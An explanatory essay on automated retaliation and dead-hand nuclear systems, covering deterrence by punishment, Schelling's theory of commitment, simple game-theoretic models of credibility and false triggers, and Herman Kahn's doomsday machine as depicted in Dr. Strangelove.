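# Automated retaliation and dead-hand systems as devices for credible deterrence

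## Why might a threat to retaliate fail to convince?

A dead-hand system is a device, discussed mainly in nuclear strategy, that orders retaliation or helps to order it when the people authorised to do so are dead, out of contact or unwilling. The best-known example is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War and Western writers called the Dead Hand. Some designs leave the last step to a person, while others would start the counterattack once set conditions were met, without a further human decision, which is usually called automated retaliation. Strategists have taken such devices seriously because they might correct weaknesses in the threat to retaliate, on which nuclear deterrence depends.

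### Deterrence by punishment

Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, in which a state tries to make an attack fail, for example with interceptors, from deterrence by punishment, in which it threatens to do the attacker serious harm afterwards. Nuclear Policy 101's lecture notes, *Deterrence* (2025), trace the distinction to a 1961 book by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Nuclear deterrence relies heavily on punishment because no state can reliably stop a large missile attack. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes nuclear deterrence as preventing attack by ensuring that any aggressor would suffer unacceptable harm in retaliation.

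Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that a threat burdens the side making it only when it fails. If the opponent holds back, there is nothing to carry out. If the opponent attacks anyway, carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener, who by then may have no reason to do it. An opponent who works this out beforehand will ignore the threat.

Credibility, the degree to which the threatened party believes that retaliation would follow, is separate from the ability to retaliate. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the difference in *Arms and Influence*, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* (2026). Nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, yet he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France, or that American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France, although the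 army and the missiles were the same in both cases. Schelling added that nations sometimes make a threat sincerely and then change their minds, so a threat's sincerity does not settle whether it will be carried out.

A little arithmetic helps to locate the doubt. Suppose that an attacker expects to gain G by attacking and to lose H if the victim retaliates, and that it puts the probability of retaliation at p. If it cares only about the expected result, it holds back when p × H is greater than G. The probability p is itself a product:

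p = s × c × w

Here s is the probability that enough of the victim's weapons survive the attack. Given that they do, c is the probability that somebody with authority to use them is alive and able to reach them, and w is the probability that this person then chooses to fire.

With s at 0.9 and both c and w at 0.5, p comes to about 0.23. If the attacker stands to gain 10 and to lose 100, attacking is still a bad idea, because the expected loss of about 23 exceeds the gain. Nuclear deterrence can therefore work despite a good deal of doubt, because H is so large. But G has to include the value of avoiding whatever the attacker fears will happen if it waits, and a government that expects to be the next victim may think it has an enormous amount to gain by attacking first.

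### Weapons that survive

Nuclear states have put great effort into securing a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation with forces that survive an enemy's first attack. The standard way to do this is to spread the weapons across several kinds of launcher. The United States keeps missiles in silos and on submarines, and bombs and cruise missiles on aircraft. The submarines are the hardest to destroy, as Hays (2026) notes in *On the Precipice*, but they are also the hardest to communicate with in a war.

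Under mutual assured destruction, two opponents each have a second strike large enough to ruin the other, so neither can escape ruin by striking first. The phrase describes what the surviving forces could do, but calling the destruction "assured" also assumes that c and w are close to 1. Automation is an attempt to make that assumption true.

### The doubt about will

After several hundred warheads had landed, a president who considered only future consequences could well conclude that there was nothing to gain by firing back. The threat to retaliate would already have failed to prevent the attack, and carrying it out would not revive anyone. It would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack, and if the enemy had kept missiles in reserve, it might provoke another strike on the remaining cities. *Nuclear Speed*, a commentary on the trade site Warrior Maven, adds that the generals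 and missile crews might also decide that revenge is no reason to kill millions of innocent people.

This first gap is a doubt in the attacker's mind, and it is easy to overstate. People retaliate out of anger and duty as well as calculation. A president might also have a forward-looking reason to retaliate, which is to destroy the enemy's remaining missiles before they are launched. The Congressional Research Service, which does research for the US Congress, notes that military law obliges crews to follow legal orders, and that doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal. No leader has ever had to choose whether to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, so nobody has good evidence about w, but an attacker would be reckless to assume that it was zero. The doubt probably grows when the attack is small or falls on an ally.

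### The doubt about orders

The second gap is that a country willing to retaliate may be unable to give the order. A decapitation strike aims to kill a country's leaders, or cut their links with the forces, before they can order retaliation. Brown and Lewis explain in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* that as the superpowers' arsenals grew, planners worried less about an attack that would destroy every weapon and more about one that would leave forces intact with nobody to command them. Nuclear explosions would also disrupt cables, radio and satellite channels through blast, radiation and electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disables electronics.

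Such a strike targets nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and links that a state uses to decide on nuclear use and order it. American NC3 has roughly 250 separate ground, air and space systems by some estimates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). They include satellites and radars that watch for missiles, command posts in bunkers and aircraft, and the channels that carry orders to silos, submarines and bombers. Cortino and Murphy call the governing requirement "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a launch that the president orders, and must never launch without that order or by accident.

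The two halves of the rule conflict. Giving one person sole authority, as the United States does, is a good way to guard against unauthorised launches, but it also makes that person a target. American precautions included bunkers at Raven Rock and Mount Weather, an airborne command post, and the briefcase of launch materials that a military aide carries near the president. The Soviet leadership, which Brown and Lewis judge to have been much more worried about decapitation, had a command post cut into a granite mountain in the Urals. How well any of this would work in a real war is uncertain, and experts often question whether the American links would survive.

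The short time available makes retaliation harder. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast might take half that. The schedule below covers the longer case and follows *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by the late Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens in the United States |
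|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that an attack is under way |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers alert the president and call in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options |
| 10–17 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; the president deliberates |
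| 17–20 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–27 | Crews verify the order and the silo missiles leave |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

That leaves about seven minutes for the decision. Other estimates range from two or three minutes at best, in Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, to "at most twelve minutes", which Brown and Lewis take from a 2012 commission of the disarmament group Global Zero. All of them start from the same half hour, but they seem to differ in how much of it they set aside for ruling out a false alarm and getting the missiles out of the ground.

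A submarine-launched missile leaves too little time for the schedule. If the flight takes fifteen minutes, a warhead aimed at Washington arrives while the president is still deliberating. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected, in which case there would be no deliberation.

### Four steps from a human decision to a machine's

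"Automated" devices can be sorted into four levels by who or what makes the final decision to retaliate, which is the most important distinction here.

1. *A person decides and machines transmit.* The person with ordinary authority gives the order, and technology carries it. The United States places itself here: its 2022 review of nuclear policy promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. The Emergency Rocket Communications System, an American missile of the 1960s that would have broadcast launch orders from the sky, also belongs at this step, since it automated the message and left the decision alone.
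2. *A subordinate decides under pre-delegation.* Leaders give officers authority in advance to use the weapons in stated circumstances, such as the loss of contact with the capital. A person still has to choose to fire.
3. *A machine acts subject to a human veto.* The machine begins the launch when its conditions hold, and somebody has an opportunity to stop it.
4. *A machine acts alone.* Slantchev calls this "automatic fulfillment": the system retaliates by itself, and nobody can stop it once somebody has activated it.

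The largest change comes between pre-delegation and a machine with a human veto, because inaction then leads to a launch instead of preventing one. Under pre-delegation, the missiles stay where they are if the officer with delegated authority freezes or dies, but the machine launches them if the same happens to the person holding the veto. A veto therefore offers little protection in the case for which governments would want the machine, an attack that has killed everyone able to use the veto.

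The scale does not measure how much of the rest of the process is automatic. A state could use computers to detect missiles, predict their targets and draw up options, and still be at the first step as long as its leader made the decision.

### Warning triggers and detonation triggers

A retaliatory system also needs evidence of an attack. The two main kinds are signs of incoming missiles, used by a warning trigger, and nuclear explosions on the protected territory, used by a detonation trigger. The United States has sensors for both. Infrared satellites and radars detect launches, and detectors, mostly on GPS satellites, register explosions. The US warning system checks for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, before it reports an attack to the president.

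Firing on the first kind of evidence, before anything has exploded, is called "launch on warning". Many writers, including Lewis and the Congressional Research Service, also call this "launch under attack", but Hays uses that term for firing only after the first detonations. Waiting until the attack is over before firing is called "riding it out".

A warning trigger lets a state launch its silo missiles before they are destroyed, and lets its leaders decide while they are still alive. But they must act within minutes on a prediction, and a false alarm could start the war that the system exists to prevent. Detonations are much firmer evidence, but they do not identify the attacker, and a device that waits for them must keep working after they occur. Waiting also means losing any weapons that the first warheads destroy, which is a serious problem for silo missiles but hardly affects submarines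 at sea.

A country with submarines, then, can plan to ride out an attack before retaliating, and Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current American policy permits this. But submarines protect the weapons, not the president, and the longer a state plans to wait, the more it depends on somebody surviving to give the order. Dumbacher describes one proposal meant to avoid this problem, in which the president would "decide under attack", ordering retaliation at once but scheduling it for later. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because it raises problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies.

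### Which device closes which gap

Better communications, such as bunkers, flying command posts and message rockets, raise c, the chance that a willing leader can reach the forces, but they don't change w, the chance that the leader is willing to retaliate. Launch on warning also raises c, because the leader decides while still alive, and it raises s, because the silo missiles are launched before they can be destroyed. Its effect on w is unclear. A president with a few minutes and an unconfirmed alarm may be more reluctant to fire than one who has already seen a city destroyed.

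Pre-delegation addresses the same gap by giving more people the authority to decide, so that killing one of them achieves less. It may also strengthen will. Slantchev suggests that a threat becomes more credible if it passes to an agent who is less tempted to back out, such as a military command with a clear mission to defend the country. This depends entirely on the agent, since an officer with the president's scruples would not increase w.

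Only the last two steps of the scale bear directly on leaders' will to retaliate. If leaders can only veto the retaliation, a hesitant leader must act to stop it, whereas before, doing nothing was enough. Removing the veto makes hesitation irrelevant, provided that the system is already running when the attack comes. But if leaders switch it on only in a crisis, or can switch it off, the attacker may still doubt that it will be on.

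A system that protects against decapitation need not prevent a surviving leader from having second thoughts. Suppose a device retaliates fully automatically, but only once the leadership has fallen silent. Destroying the capital will trigger it, but if an attacker spares the capital, the device will stay inactive and the president will still have to weigh revenge against the cities left standing.

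## How can giving up the choice to hold back strengthen a threat?

An attacker can doubt a leader's will to retaliate only because the leader has a choice. Schelling concluded that giving up the choice can help the leader, provided that the other side sees it happen. He argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A step that binds oneself in this way is called a commitment.

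In his example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house wants to get it for $16,000. If he merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. His limit is now real, so he gets his price unless the seller refuses out of spite.

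Some threats are believable without any added commitment. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling recalls Churchill's promise that the British would fight on the beaches. Nobody supposed that Churchill had sat up all night calculating whether this was the right policy. Threatening to go to war with Germany over Poland was different, because a government could have decided not to do it. Commitment is a way to make threats of this kind as believable as a promise to resist invasion.

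Strategists usually illustrate the idea with chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the other must swerve or crash. Slantchev describes a crisis with the same structure, in which a player scores 1 for standing firm while the other gives way, −1 for giving way alone, 0 if both give way and −5 if both stand firm. When neither can commit in advance, Slantchev expects each to stand firm one time in five, for an average score of −0.2. A player who visibly removes his option of giving way scores 1, because the other's best reply is to give way.

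A retaliatory device differs from the steering wheel because its commitment must be conditional. The driver is committed to going straight whatever the other driver does. A state committed to firing whatever its enemy did would give the enemy no reason to hold back, so the state must be bound to fire if the enemy attacks, and only then.

### A game with one attacker and one defender

Suppose an attacker chooses whether to attack, and the defender, if attacked, chooses whether to retaliate. The payoffs below are invented, but their order reflects the problem. Retaliation is terrible for the attacker, and it also leaves the defender worse off than holding back would.

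| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | +10 | −50 |
| Attack with retaliation | −100 | −80 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working back. The defender decides last. After an attack, holding back gives the defender −50 and retaliating gives −80, so a defender who is free to choose holds back. The attacker can predict this. It expects +10 from attacking and 0 from not attacking, so it attacks, and the defender ends up with −50.

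Now suppose the defender has bound itself to retaliate, and the attacker knows this. The attacker would get −100 from attacking and 0 from not attacking, so it doesn't attack. The defender gets 0 instead of −50 because it gave up the option not to retaliate, which it would have wanted to use if attacked.

The result depends on the defender preferring −50 to −80. A leader who would retaliate anyway needs a device only as insurance against decapitation.

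### How certain must retaliation be?

Retaliation does not have to be certain. If it follows an attack with probability p, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p

The attacker's expected payoff is negative when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. In general, the threshold is G/(G + L), where G is the attacker's gain from an unanswered attack and L is its net loss from an answered one. (The earlier arithmetic used H, the harm before subtracting the attacker's gain, which would be 110 here.) Schelling sets the gain to 1 and writes the loss as X, so the same threshold becomes 1/(1 + X).

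The 23 per cent chance worked out earlier is well above this threshold, so automating the response to make it nearly certain would add nothing against this attacker. It would matter against an attacker with more to gain, because with L still at 100, a 23 per cent chance is not enough to deter once G exceeds about 30.

The defender also has a reason to prefer the smaller probability, because threats can fail for reasons unrelated to their size, such as a message that never arrives or an enemy whose aims the defender has misjudged. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the attack will come whatever the defender threatens. The defender's expected loss is then 4 if retaliation is certain, compared with 2.65 if the chance of retaliation is 10 per cent. On these assumptions, Schelling concludes that the best threat barely exceeds the threshold.

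But the defender would have to know where the threshold is. Schelling concedes that if possible opponents vary widely in how much they fear retaliation, each increase in its probability will deter a few more of them. Real governments know very little about G and L, so they have some reason to want a margin of safety.

### What false triggers do to the threat

A device may also fire when nobody has attacked. Let q be the probability of this over the period in question, and suppose for simplicity that mistaken retaliation costs the other side the same L. Holding back is no longer worth 0 to the attacker, since it may suffer retaliation anyway. It now compares

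- attacking: G(1 − p) − Lp
- holding back: −Lq

It holds back only if the second is greater than the first, which is the case when

L(p − q) > G(1 − p)

With G at 10, L at 100 and p at 0.5, deterrence works as long as q is below 0.45. With p at 0.2, q must be below 0.12. These limits describe only the attacker's incentives. The defender would also suffer in the resulting war, so it would find a device intolerable at far lower error rates.

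In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* (2018), the economist Roger Myerson states that a punishment's deterrent value is proportional to the probability that it follows a provocation minus the probability that it comes without one. So a state has to convince its enemies of its restraint as well as its resolve, because enemies who expect punishment however they behave may decide it is better to fight now. Myerson thinks that weak states generally have more trouble convincing others of their resolve, and powerful states of their restraint. If he is right, a strong state that automates retaliation may be making its resolve more credible when it has more trouble convincing enemies of its restraint.

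However, false triggers do not always give an enemy more reason to attack. Schelling considers a threat that might be carried out by accident before the opponent has had time to comply, and finds that this risk does not change the opponent's threshold. The same result follows from the formula above. Suppose that the device would misfire with probability q whether or not the enemy attacked, and that if it does not misfire, it retaliates against a real attack with probability r. Then p equals q + (1 − q)r, and the inequality reduces to r > G/(G + L), which is again 1/11. The enemy faces the same risk of a misfire either way, so that risk does not affect its choice.

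The risk of a misfire affects the attacker's choice if attacking would get rid of the device. Suppose the chance of a misfire, q, is 0.08, and a surprise strike on the device and the missiles it controls would leave only a 0.15 chance of retaliation and no later misfires. Attacking now has an expected payoff of −6.5, and holding back has one of −8, so the attacker strikes. If the device never misfired, the same 0.15 chance of retaliation would have deterred the attack. An unreliable device is therefore most dangerous when an enemy thinks it can destroy the device.

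### What a commitment device needs

Governments most often commit themselves by staking their reputation. Myerson regards reputation as the main force that keeps threats and promises credible, since others will be less willing to believe a state that has broken its word. But Slantchev notes that this works only if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. A leader deciding whether to retaliate after the country has been destroyed may see no future dealings to protect, in which case something other than reputation must make the threat credible.

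The defender must give up the choice in a way that is hard to reverse. After an attack, both sides would be better off if the defender dropped its threat, so the attacker will look for a way to get it dropped. Even the house buyer's bet has this weakness, because the seller could pay the third person a small sum to release him. Schelling contrasts the bet with a man who carries explosives on his body and has no control over them. An assailant has more to fear from him than from a man who could decide not to set them off. Similarly, an attacker facing a device with an off switch could destroy one base and then offer a ceasefire if the defender turned the device off.

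The other side must also know about the commitment before it acts, and an announcement may not be enough. According to Slantchev, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the Americans that Soviet rockets would fly automatically if fighting broke out over Berlin. A leader can say that whether or not the machinery exists. Showing the machinery would be more convincing, but Schelling points out that evidence of a military capability can help the enemy defeat it, and proof that a hidden device exists could easily do so.

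Finally, the commitment must be conditional on the right act, and Schelling and Myerson give conflicting advice on how to specify it. Schelling wants the trigger to leave as little as possible to judgement. If the threatener can interpret the condition, the enemy will expect it to choose an interpretation that lets it avoid fighting. He therefore prefers to attach threats to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones. Myerson replies that no finite set of words can define exactly what a state wants to prevent, and that an enemy may find an equally harmful act that the definition doesn't cover. He would have the state announce general principles and let sympathetic observers abroad judge whether its response was appropriate.

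An automatic device has to be built as Schelling advises, so it has the weakness that Myerson describes. An enemy can advance in steps too small to set it off, which strategists call salami tactics. Slantchev imagines Soviet advisers arriving in East Germany, then tanks for training, then a division to keep order, until West Berlin is cut off without any single step looking like an invasion. A device triggered by nuclear explosions would not respond to any of these steps.

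Schelling's remedy is to divide the punishment as well, so that each small step brings a small penalty. This is impossible with a device that has only one enormous response. He also warns that a threat of all-out retaliation gives an enemy who has decided to defy it every reason to begin with an all-out attack.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling had another solution, which needs no machine. A threat that one "may" retaliate is normally weak, because it admits that one still has a choice. It is stronger if the outcome is partly beyond one's control. In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who floors the accelerator and demands that he throw the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker knows the driver does not want to crash, but at that speed they may crash anyway, and the danger continues until he throws the gun out.

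Schelling argued that a country could deter an enemy with a "threat that leaves something to chance". In a nuclear crisis, both sides put forces on alert, and a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread movement could start a war that neither government had decided to fight. Soviet leaders might fear this even if they did not believe that Washington would deliberately go to war over a small encroachment. Schelling thought that fighting a limited war had a similar effect, because even troops too weak to stop an invasion would raise the risk of a larger war. If a one-in-twenty chance of general war failed to deter the enemy, there would still be a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war.

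An automatic threat is meant to carry no risk until someone crosses the line, and then to make retaliation almost certain. A threat that leaves something to chance endangers both sides from the start of the confrontation, and the danger grows the longer it lasts. Such a threat must still be conditional in Myerson's sense, because it works only if the risk falls when the enemy backs down. General belligerence would not have this effect, and Myerson expects it mainly to frighten allies.

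A threat that relies on a contest of nerves also needs time to work. A blockade or a slow advance gives the enemy days to feel the risk and retreat, but a surprise attack on the capital is over before the contest can begin. Dead-hand systems are meant for such surprise attacks, so the two kinds of threat can replace each other less often than their common origin suggests.

The political scientist Robert Powell (1988) modelled brinkmanship, the contest in running such risks, as sequential bargaining between two states that are each uncertain of the other's resolve. The basic calculation is short. Let w be the value to a state of prevailing, s the value of giving way and d the value of disaster. If standing firm carries a risk r of disaster and otherwise leads to victory, it is better than giving way when

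(1 − r)w + rd > s

which is the same as

r < (w − s)/(w − d)

The ratio on the right is the largest risk the state would be willing to run, and it measures the state's resolve. In an example with the earlier payoffs, the attack is a gradual advance that the attacker can still call off. The attacker values prevailing at 10, giving way at 0 and disaster at −100, so its limit is 10/110, the same 1/11 as before. The defender values them at 0, −50 and −80, so its limit is 50/80, or 62.5 per cent. The defender would never choose to retaliate outright, yet the largest risk it would run is nearly seven times the attacker's.

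If both sides knew these limits, the attacker would have no reason to start. Uncertainty keeps a crisis going because each side can raise the risk a little in the hope that the other is about to reach its limit. Powell's later paper, *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), adds a trade-off between military power and risk that standard accounts of brinkmanship had left out. In its model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve.

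### Somebody still has to choose

Powell's models treat the risk of nuclear war as "autonomous", meaning that being in a crisis creates it. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, object that this leaves out a human decision, because even an accidental nuclear explosion does not start a nuclear war until a leader decides to respond. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, but neither government responded by going to war.

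Powell raised a similar difficulty in 1985, arguing that a threat left to chance still depends on someone acting irrationally. If no sane leader would take the last step, an opponent has much less to fear from accidents. Pauly and McDermott accept that rational leaders would not take it, but reply that leaders are often not rational. They become angry, frightened or humiliated, misread the enemy, and overestimate how well they control events. Some of the chance therefore comes from the leaders themselves, and an opponent who cannot predict their reactions has reason to be careful. Subordinates, such as officers who already have authority to fire, can add to that chance.

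Pauly and McDermott exaggerate how much they differ from Schelling, who included panic, madness and misread intentions among the ways an inadvertent war might begin. But they are right that an accident can become a nuclear war only through somebody's decision, and a model that treats escalation as a lottery hides this. The psychological research and historical examples they offer cannot show how often leaders would decide to escalate.

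They allow one exception, "a preexisting doomsday machine". A machine that retaliates without a human veto would solve the problem of will more completely than brinkmanship can, because it would remove the decision that they say Schelling's theory neglects. An enemy would no longer need to judge a president's temper, only whether the sensors and the launch system would work.

Automating retaliation also removes the point at which leaders stopped in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Pauly and McDermott compare accidents in a crisis to slipping from a cliff on to a ledge, where a climber may be hurt but can still decide to climb back up. If an accident met the machine's conditions, leaders would have no such choice. A leader might recognise a single explosion at an air base as an accident with one of the country's own bombs, but a simple detonation trigger would launch a strike. A human veto would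 restore the choice, but only if somebody was alive and willing to use it within the time allowed.

### When both sides commit themselves

So far the defender has committed itself first and the attacker has found out in time. But the attacker may be able to bind itself too, for example by ordering an attack that it cannot recall. The possible results, with the attacker's payoff first, are:

| | Defender free | Defender bound to retaliate |
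|---|---|---|
| Attacker free | +10, −50 | 0, 0 |
| Attacker bound to attack | +10, −50 | −100, −80 |

An attacker that commits itself first can make the defender's device pointless, because a defender that sees the attack will come regardless would rather stay free to hold back and lose 50 than be bound to retaliate and lose 80. If the defender commits itself first, the attacker gives up. If each commits itself before learning what the other has done, they get the worst outcome in the table.

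Schelling illustrates the danger with two people who bargain by post. Each person's offer binds him when he signs it, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives, so either may sign without knowing that the other is already committed. Fear of this can discourage both from signing. It can also favor the one who is known to be out of reach, since nothing the other sends can stop him from committing himself.

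Slantchev sees a race of this kind in the summer of 1914. Armies could not easily stop mobilising once they had started, and a country that hesitated risked being caught unprepared. Russia ordered full mobilisation partly because a partial one, aimed at Austria-Hungary, would have left it exposed to Germany. The German plan left almost no time for diplomacy because it required an attack on Belgium within two days of mobilising, to seize the railway junction at Liège. Historians disagree about how much the timetables mattered compared with deliberate decisions for war, but the plans made it risky to wait and see what the other side would do.

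The target of a threat can also try to make itself immune by acting before the threatener is committed, convincing the threatener that it is too stubborn to listen, or making itself hard to find. Schelling remarks that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home. These tactics work by persuading the threatener that a commitment would be useless, so the target must use them before the commitment is made. If a government ignores a warning about a device already in operation, or takes it for a bluff, and then attacks, the device will still fire, and both sides will suffer the retaliation that the threat was supposed to make unnecessary.

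## What is wrong with a doomsday machine?

The doomsday machine is the most extreme form of commitment. It is a hypothetical device that automatically destroys everyone, including its owner, if somebody crosses a stated line. Herman Kahn, a physicist and strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, described it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). Air Force Magazine printed an abridged version as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn supposed that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to end human life. Its owners would bury it, perhaps thousands of feet down, and connect it to a computer linked to hundreds of sensors around the country. If the computer detected, say, five nuclear explosions on American territory, it would set off the device, and nobody could stop it.

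Kahn did not want anyone to build a doomsday machine. He expected readers to reject the idea, and he wanted them to notice that their reasons also counted against policies their governments already followed.

### Kahn's six requirements

Kahn wrote that a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable, according to Wohlstetter (2010) in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of his work. A doomsday machine meets most of these requirements better than any real weapon does.

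| Requirement | Does the machine meet it? |
|---|---|
| Frightening | Yes. The attacker would die along with the attacker's whole population. |
| Inexorable | Yes. No leader can call it off, and an enemy would struggle to destroy it so far underground. |
| Persuasive | Yes, if the enemy knows about it. The enemy need not believe that anyone would have the will to retaliate. |
| Cheap | Fairly. $10 billion was about a fifth of what the United States spent on defence in 1960. |
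| Non-accident-prone | Kahn thought so, but it is doubtful. |
| Controllable | No. |

In a longer extract on the quotation site Quotewise, Kahn says the machine minimises the chance of accident or miscalculation, although elsewhere he makes an exception for coding errors. A threshold of five explosions protects against a stray bomb or a single broken sensor, but not against a fault in the computer that counts the explosions. Nobody could rehearse the whole sequence to find out whether it worked.

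Senior officers and officials rejected the doomsday machine almost unanimously, but Kahn was disturbed that some scientists and engineers liked it. The expense reassured him, because budget officials would question a project of that size, and he was sure their questions would stop it.

His main objection was the lack of control. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. He thought that letting leaders rather than a computer control the switch would not solve this, because neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power to end the world.

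A doomsday machine would have to fail much less often than an ordinary nuclear deterrent to cause fewer expected deaths, because each failure would kill everyone. Suppose that an ordinary deterrent has a 2 per cent chance of failing over some period, and that 200 million people die if it does. The expected number of deaths is 4 million. The world had about 3 billion people in 1960, so a doomsday machine would have to fail less than once in 750 such periods, counting both misfires and attacks that it did not deter. It might be that reliable, but no government could know this beforehand, and nobody would be alive after a failure to correct the estimate.

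Kahn thought that, faced with such a choice, the West would seriously consider systems that deterred less but did less damage when they failed. He also reported asking people to choose between a force that no enemy could destroy but carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and a force that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most chose the second. The poll was informal and the 1 per cent risk had no stated time period, so the result shows little more than that people dislike causing a catastrophe themselves.

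### The policies Kahn was criticising

By 1960 many people assumed that any nuclear war would be total and automatic. On this view, governments did not need plans to limit or survive a war, because the certainty of mutual destruction would prevent one. Kahn used the term "Homicide Pact Machine" for a deterrent designed on this principle, in which each side arranges to destroy the other and neither tries to protect itself.

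He considered this better than a doomsday machine because neutral countries might survive and nobody would be killed by their own country's weapons. He thought the second difference mattered more to politicians than to intellectuals. But he saw the same faults in a milder form, and he found the idea more dangerous because people no longer found it bizarre.

Kahn argued that anyone who judges a deterrent only by how strongly it deters should want a doomsday machine. Since almost nobody wants one, he reasoned, almost everybody must also care about what happens if deterrence fails. They should then have the same concern about existing weapons, and ask how many deaths they would risk for deterrence. Kahn guessed that the United States and NATO would reluctantly accept a risk of one or two hundred million deaths.

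A supporter of mutual assured destruction can accept all of this and still prefer that policy to the alternatives, since 200 million deaths are far fewer than 3 billion. The doomsday machine is therefore a counterexample to the idea that a more certain and more terrible threat is always better, but not to mutual assured destruction itself.

Kahn also thought that building a doomsday machine, even one that never fired, would be the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking, and that some people would find it more provocative than an attack. An enemy who expects to live under such a threat indefinitely may decide to end it before the machine is finished. He doubted that either superpower would create this danger, because both benefited too much from the existing order to risk it, but he worried about ambitious or desperate countries that might acquire the technology later.

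### A commitment that nobody knows about

Stanley Kubrick borrowed the doomsday machine for his film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) after discussing it with Kahn, as Kahn's former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls in an extract published by WTTW. In the film, an American commander sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union without the president's permission. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has installed a doomsday machine that will go off if there is a single nuclear explosion or if anyone tries to disarm it. The Soviet premier had planned to announce the machine the following Monday, but one bomber gets through before then and the machine destroys the world.

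The premier acquired all the danger of a commitment and none of the benefit. His machine was like a steering wheel thrown out of the window unseen. Let π be the probability that an enemy gives to the machine's existence, and r the chance of retaliation that it would expect without one. An enemy then puts the total chance of retaliation at

π + (1 − π)r

If π is zero, the enemy behaves exactly as it would if the machine did not exist. A rumour might be enough to deter it, because the loss is so large. An attacker that stands to gain 10 and lose 1,000 will hold back if it sees a 1 per cent chance of the loss. But a government that keeps its machine completely secret cannot count on a rumour. The Soviet Union did not publicise Perimeter either, although it may have had better reasons than the premier in the film.

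Announcing the doomsday machine might not have saved the world in *Dr. Strangelove*. The machine was meant to deter the American government, which had not ordered the attack and tried to call it off. A threat has to deter everyone who can launch an attack, including officers acting against orders, who may not reason as their government does.

### One response to every provocation

Governments want to deter more than nuclear attack, but a doomsday machine is suited only to deterring a direct attack on the country that owns it. In *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960), Kahn distinguished deterring such an attack from using the threat of strategic war to deter other very provocative acts, such as an invasion of an ally. He added a milder kind of deterrence for lesser aggression, in which the defender makes the aggression unprofitable through limited steps, military or otherwise.

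Kahn imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" to show what would happen if a government extended the threat further. Its computer would have detailed information about world affairs, and the United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, listing in detail everything the Soviets must not do. The machine would destroy the world in response to any violation. Kahn pointed out that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and that the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side from having a doomsday machine.

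Even with only one machine, the code would be a poor way to keep order. Governments do not control everyone who acts in their name. A border patrol may get lost, a pilot may disobey orders, or saboteurs may cause damage without anyone knowing who sent them. A government can investigate such an event or demand compensation, but the machine could only ignore it or kill everyone.

If the code covers only major attacks, an enemy can launch smaller ones without setting off the machine. Taken literally, Kahn's five-bomb trigger would let an enemy destroy four American cities. The United States would then have to respond with its ordinary forces, as if it had never built the machine. It would also have reason to fear the machine as much as its enemy did, because any fifth explosion, including an accident with one of its own bombs, would end the world. It is also unclear how long the computer should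 keep counting the first four explosions. If the count resets after a month, an enemy can wait and start again, but if it never resets, an accident today leaves the country permanently closer to the limit.

Lowering the number of explosions that triggers a doomsday machine helps it deter smaller attacks but also lets smaller accidents set it off. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single accidental or unauthorised explosion on the defended territory, and a one-in-a-million chance of five. Over fifty years, a machine set to five explosions would have about a 0.005 per cent chance of ending the world by mistake, while one set to a single explosion, like the Soviet device in *Dr. Strangelove*, would have an almost 5 per cent chance.

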